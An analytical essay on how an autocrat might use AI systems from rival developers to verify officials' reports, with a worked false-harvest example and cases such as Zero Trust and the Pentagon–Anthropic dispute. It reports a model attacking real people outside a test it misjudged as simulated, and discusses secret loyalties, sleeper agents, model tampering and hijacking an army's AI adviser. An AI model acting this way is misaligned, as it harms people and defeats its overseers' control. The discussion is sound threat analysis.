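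Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise that the UK institute had set it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. A ruler's model that made the same mistake might accuse a real official as carelessly as it would a character in an exercise.

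Planted frauds still measure ability reasonably well, since a model that misses them when it suspects a test will probably miss them at other times too. To measure honesty, the ruler would do better to use real ledgers from past years whose frauds were discovered later, as long as the models never read about those frauds in training. These ledgers contain no planted fraud that could reveal the test, though he will have far fewer than 300 of them.

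## Who builds, feeds and runs the AI systems

Even two honest and able AI systems would depend on people to run them, supply their records and carry their reports to the ruler. Suppose a province grows 80,000 tonnes of grain, but its governor, hoping for a promotion, reports 100,000. The ruler has two AI systems from different developers check the figure against tax records, bank data and satellite images, and neither system sees the other's work. Several people could still make both systems confirm the governor's figure, even if the developers never communicate.

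### A false harvest, from the field to the palace

The governor will probably start by falsifying the data. If the state takes 30 per cent of the grain as tax, his reported harvest of 100,000 tonnes should bring in 30,000, but the real harvest of 80,000 yields only 24,000. He can take the missing 6,000 tonnes from the provincial reserve, or from villages that will then go hungry. The bank data should show what merchants paid farmers for their grain, so he also needs a friend at the state bank to add false payments.

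The governor can't change the satellite images, but they show only that there are 20,000 hectares of crops and how green they are. To estimate the yield, analysts compare the images with sample fields where somebody has weighed the harvest. If the governor's agronomists report 5 tonnes a hectare from those fields instead of the true 4, both systems will calculate a harvest of 100,000 tonnes from genuine images, and all three sources will agree on the wrong figure.

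The ruler can guard against this by having a small sample of fields inspected. If yields vary from field to field with a standard deviation of 1 tonne a hectare, the average of 20 randomly chosen fields will usually fall within half a tonne of the true average. An inspector who cuts and weighs a small plot in each of 20 fields could therefore tell an average yield of 4 tonnes a hectare from one of 5. He has to choose the fields himself, because officials can stage the ones they show him. In 1958 Chinese officials moved rice plants from several fields into one to show visitors record crops.

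An engineer at one developer could also tamper with its system so that it accepts whatever this governor reports, but he couldn't alter the other developer's system. The agriculture ministry could influence both systems if it gave the developers the same past harvest figures for training. If those figures were always a quarter too high, both systems would learn to treat the exaggeration as normal.

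Even with honest records and sound models, an operator has to decide how far an estimate must fall below the reported harvest to set off an alarm. Suppose each system's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the reported harvest. If the alarm goes off whenever an estimate is more than 10 per cent below the report, each system has an 84 per cent chance of catching this governor, whose real harvest is 20 per cent below what he reported. It will also flag about 16 of every 100 honest governors. If the operator raises the threshold to 25 per cent, the system will flag fewer than one honest governor in a hundred, but its chance of catching this one falls to 31 per cent.

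Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that better technology can't remove it when real threats are rare and people change their behaviour to avoid detection. They write mainly about police systems that watch citizens, but the same choice arises in systems that watch governors. An operator who wants to protect a governor can truthfully say that he raised the threshold to spare the innocent. If his office runs both systems, he can protect the governor from both.

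The ruler's secretary then summarizes the two long reports in one page. He can say that both found the harvest broadly in line with expectations. If the ruler has a third AI system write the page instead, whoever writes its instructions has the power the secretary had.

| Stage | Who could bend both reports | Who could bend only one |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The governor, with help from the tax office, the bank and the agronomists | A clerk who sends one developer a false file |
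| Model | The ministry that supplies both developers' training figures | An engineer at one developer |
| Operation | The head of an office that runs both systems | An operator who runs one system |
| Summary | The secretary who summarises both reports | A messenger who carries one report |

People who can distort both reports matter much more than those who can distort only one. Suppose each report has a 5 per cent chance of being distorted separately, and at each of three of the four stages there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody distorts both. Separate interference would then distort both reports in 0.25 per cent of cases, and shared interference would do so in nearly 9 per cent. Adding a third developer would cut the first figure to about 0.01 per cent but would not change the second.

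The ruler would do better to give each system its own records, operators and way of reporting to him. That would require two offices with separate staff and chiefs, much like the competing agencies he had before he bought the AI systems.

### The case for AI checks

The governor in this example still needs far more help than he would against one human inspector, whom he could bribe. He needs accomplices in the tax office, the bank and the agronomy service. If each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing him, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will. If the systems check each of his ten districts separately, and he needs three accomplices in every district, the chance rises to 96 per cent.

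Comparing large numbers of records used to take more clerks than a ruler could spare. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that AI tools can now merge and analyse records on officials that were once kept in separate systems. This worries her because civil servants can resist abuses of power only while politicians can't see everything they do. A ruler who can use these tools to detect a false harvest report can also use them to find an official who quietly refused to confiscate a village's food.

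In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe two ways AI could free an autocrat from unreliable subordinates (summarised in Gunitsky 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*). AI could monitor subordinates without the help of informants, who have interests of their own, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending. It could also replace subordinates. The head of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its presenters don't exist and won't get arrested. They also won't interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as a Russian television editor did in March 2022.

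If replacement worked, the ruler would no longer have to choose between able deputies and loyal ones. Some governments have announced large plans. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised to hand half of federal operations to AI agents within two years. So far these are only promises, and the officials making them may be saying what their rulers want to hear.

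*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, takes the idea furthest. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do all their work and obey one person, who would then need no one else's cooperation. It presents this as a danger to prevent, and the systems it describes are much more capable than those of 2025 and include robots that replace soldiers. A system that checks harvests replaces some informers, but the ruler still needs people to grow the grain, collect it and arrest the governor.

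### What happened to Zero Trust

China has already tried something close to the harvest check. Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), in the *South China Morning Post*, describes a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. Zero Trust could search more than 150 government databases and map officials' relatives and friends. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car or a government contract in a cousin's name, and alerted the authorities when the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level. If officials fabricated data, the system could check it against other sources, including satellite images that showed whether a village's planned road had been built.

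Since 2012 Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. It is hard to say whether that was a lot. The party tested the system in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country, while disciplining some 1.4 million members and employees nationwide. An average share of those cases for the test areas would have been about 14,000, so the figure doesn't show that Zero Trust found more corruption than ordinary investigators did. Chen doesn't say how many honest officials it flagged or how many corrupt ones it missed.

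Gunitsky writes that local governments began rolling back Zero Trust in 2019 because it worked too well for the bureaucrats it monitored. Some, including Mayang county in Hunan, had already switched it off when Chen's report appeared that February. Resistance from officials is a likely reason. One researcher said the team had chosen poor and remote places to avoid provoking powerful bureaucrats, and a party inspector who still used the system said his agency was under enormous pressure. But Chen's sources were mostly unnamed people who had worked on the project, and none of the local governments answered his questions. Some officials also objected that no law let a computer search confidential databases. This was a fair point, though it may have been an excuse.

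Zero Trust had weaknesses at several stages in the harvest example. No officials wanted to hand over their data, though they usually did after "a bit of pressure". Party inspectors trained the system by marking suspicious items in old cases, so it probably missed some of what they had missed. When it raised an alarm, the suspect's superior could contact him and help him stop before he made bigger mistakes. This may have been humane, but a superior who shared in the profits could also use the warning to hide them.

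*AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang 2026) reports that the party's central discipline commission again promised to use AI against hidden corruption. In Zhejiang province, a system that checks public bidding flagged several projects, and in January 2025 investigators detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets who had taken bribes from bidders. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, this story comes from a documentary by the state broadcaster. The broadcaster was unlikely to feature a case where the system accused an honest man. Chinese guidelines for these systems treat their findings as a "reference" for human investigators. This protects innocent officials from the machine's mistakes, but it also lets an investigator ignore an alarm about a friend.

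### Forged inputs and unenforced orders

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that any such system can escape the influence of the officials beneath it. Local officials may hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to overstate how reliable the systems are. Precise figures on a screen may persuade the ruler more than a nervous governor would, even if that governor supplied them.

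Their clearest example is from Henan province in central China. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and people with a red code couldn't travel or enter public places. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at several rural banks, depositors who couldn't withdraw their savings planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. City investigators later counted 1,317 depositors with false red codes and punished five officials.

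The officials in Henan could change people's health codes directly, without faking any medical tests. The false codes then misled everyone who relied on them, from railway guards to health planners. Even two AI systems from the best developers would have reported an outbreak among bank customers if they had only the codes to go on. A system that compared the codes with test results and travel records could have exposed the false ones in minutes. Falsifying the codes would also have been harder if the officials who used them hadn't been able to edit them.

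Knowing the truth may not help the ruler much if nobody will act on it. "Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem" (Lian, 2026) argues that however much autocrats can see, they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. The ruler may learn from both systems that the harvest was 80,000 tonnes and order the governor's arrest. If the provincial police chief helped to empty the reserve, he'll find reasons to delay. Most of the officials whom Zero Trust caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. If robots can one day make the arrest, Lian's argument weakens, but Forethought's concern becomes much more serious.

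### Engineers as the new guard

Gunitsky and Schneier think the ruler may come to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain his AI systems instead of on his old subordinates. They call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which installed and overthrew emperors. The engineers choose which threats the system flags and how it presents them, and the ruler doesn't understand their work well enough to check it.

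They illustrate the danger with the mutiny of June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his mercenaries towards Moscow and Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler may get such news through software that sorts intercepted calls, camera images and regional reports. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebel could help him without using force by letting the alerts arrive a few hours late, just as the Praetorian Guard could bring down Nero by abandoning him.

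An engineer who sets the threshold for an AI system's alarms has much the same power as Saddam's secretary, who decided which reports Saddam saw. But the service directors knew what they had sent, and could ask Saddam about it at their weekly meetings. If an engineer changes a threshold, there may be nobody else who knows that an alarm is missing. Software can, however, keep an exact record of every change. The danger depends largely on whether somebody outside the engineer's team keeps that record and can read it.

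Forethought recommends one simple check of this kind. After training, a developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and several people store copies of the code. The ruler's staff can then recalculate it each month and compare it with the stored copies. This would catch an engineer who secretly swaps the model, but not one who changes its instructions or its records, unless the staff fingerprint those too. It also wouldn't catch anything the developer trained into the model beforehand.

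### Developers as rivals

If one trusted team built both of a ruler's AI systems, its mistakes would appear in both, and one disloyal engineer might tamper with both. Comparisons of leading models have found that even those from separate developers share many errors. So the ruler needs separate developers, and they will be rivals like the agencies he tried to replace, each with a chief, a staff and a budget to defend.

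An AI developer is probably less dangerous to the ruler at first than an agency with troops, prisons or informers in the palace. A company that checks harvests has none of these and can't arrest him. But if its system checks every governor, the company's chief can protect or ruin any of them, and the governors will soon want to be his friends. If Mueller was right that political power belongs to those who have information, the developer's power will grow with every department that adopts the system.

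Forethought's worst case is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. In 2025 it thought it would be hard to build one into a prominent system unnoticed, because the work needed many skilled people and the deception was easy to discover. It expected this to change once AI systems do AI research themselves. The head of a company could then order his systems to give the next generation a secret loyalty to him, and that generation could pass it on, without any employee learning of it.

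A second developer is a fairly good protection against this danger. If the first system secretly protects the governor because he is a friend of its developer, the second developer has no reason to make its system do the same. The second system will report 80,000 tonnes of grain where the first reports 100,000, and the ruler can send someone to weigh it. Two systems secretly loyal to different people will usually disagree sooner or later. A shared blind spot is harder to detect this way, because the two models may agree for years.

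The second developer also has a reason to look for faults in the first, since he could win the other's contract. But he may invent a fault, as Ryumin did when he accused Abakumov, or try to make his competitor look dishonest by having his own system report less grain than there is. If the ruler gives the bigger contract to the developer whose system he likes better, both developers will learn to please him. He can reduce some of these problems by paying them for accuracy on harvests that his inspectors have weighed, though he can't do the same for plots against him that never happened.

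The ruler can also keep developers away from the cases. A developer who sells a finished model and never learns which province it is checking will find it harder to favour a particular governor. The operators can remove names from the records, although a model might still identify a province from its satellite images. The operators will still know the names, so the ruler has to have a different operator run each developer's system.

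### Foreign suppliers

A ruler might prefer developers from abroad. They have no relatives among the governors and no province of their own, so they can't easily take his throne. Gunitsky points out that foreign guards are an old form of coup-proofing. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, recruited largely from Scandinavia, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts. Most autocracies would need foreign developers anyway, because they couldn't build the most advanced AI systems themselves.

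But a foreign developer has to obey its own government. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, are to operate the UAE's data centre in Abu Dhabi, so American law will govern the people who run it. Access to a foreign model can also end quickly. Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, recounts that Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026 and that three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. The company couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut the model off for everyone. Gunitsky reports that the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and that the government lifted it on 30 June.

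The ruler could wait those 18 days for a harvest report, but not for news of a mutiny. Buying from two American companies wouldn't help if one government order stopped both. One American and one Chinese supplier would be safer, since the two governments are unlikely to cut him off in the same week. But each government would learn a good deal about his country's grain, money and loyal officials, and might use it in the next trade negotiation.

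Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that a Kremlin official said on 2 December that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models, and that the state must quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. A new law already writes Russia's "spiritual and moral values" into the rules. Domestic models trained this way would end the Kremlin's dependence on foreign developers. But they may also repeat the same official ideology, in which case the Kremlin would learn little about what Russians think from the models' agreement.

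### Published models and small teams

Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. A foreign government can't switch off a copy already on the ruler's own computers, and the developer can't quietly change it. Outside researchers can examine the same file for hidden behaviour, though they may miss it. Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", systems that hide their real aims until they can act on them.

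The ruler can also use published models to check the operators, by having two teams install the same model separately and giving both the same records. With the model's random variation switched off, the two copies should produce nearly identical reports, so a large difference means that somebody has changed the instructions, the records or the model. This comparison won't reveal a mistake in the model itself, because both copies will make it, so he also needs different models to check the developers.

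The ruler still has to trust somebody to install the AI systems. The work may need only a few people, and he could get to know two teams of ten quite well. Saddam could never have personally known all the members of his Special Security, which had more than 5,500. The ruler could also require two engineers to approve every change, in line with Forethought's advice that several people should review all code. But ten people who work together every day may cover for one another, and moving them between the teams to prevent this would make the teams less independent.

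A small team is also hard to punish. If the ruler jails three of the ten engineers who understand a system, he may lose the system. When computer specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, Gunitsky writes, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages rather than threatening them. Since a government can't know in advance which engineers it will need, it has to keep all of them happy. The engineers gained these favours without plotting against anyone, because the state couldn't easily replace them.

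### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government may fear a developer's influence even when the developer is open about what it wants. In 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, disputed contract terms with Anthropic that banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

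A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its information systems was a national-security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in part that the panel's ruling conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic also argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely.

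An army that relies on a model has reason to worry about who can change it. But Anthropic had written its limits into a contract that the department could read, so they were not a secret loyalty. The dispute is better evidence of governments' fears than of developers' conduct. If the department allowed itself up to half a year to replace Anthropic, the dispute also suggests how slowly a large organisation can change suppliers.

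An autocrat who felt the same fear would face no appeals court, so he could drop every developer who set conditions and keep those who never refused him. He would then have fewer independent reports, all from developers who had learned that displeasing him could get them dropped.

Forethought advises governments to buy important systems from several independent providers, especially for the military. If the providers are about equally capable, their systems can watch one another and limit the harm a disloyal one can do. If one provider is far ahead, the others may not be able to detect what it has hidden. Forethought wrote its remedies for democracies, where legislatures, courts and outside auditors can enforce them. Some would limit the ruler himself, for example by training systems to obey the law and alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

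An autocrat will probably want those limits removed, so that the systems obey only him. But if a system obeys whoever has the ruler's password, a usurper who steals the password can control it. Forethought imagines officers who hack the AI adviser that most of the army uses and have it tell everyone that a coup has already succeeded. If half the army used another provider's system, the plotters would have to take over both systems or persuade half the officers to ignore their own.
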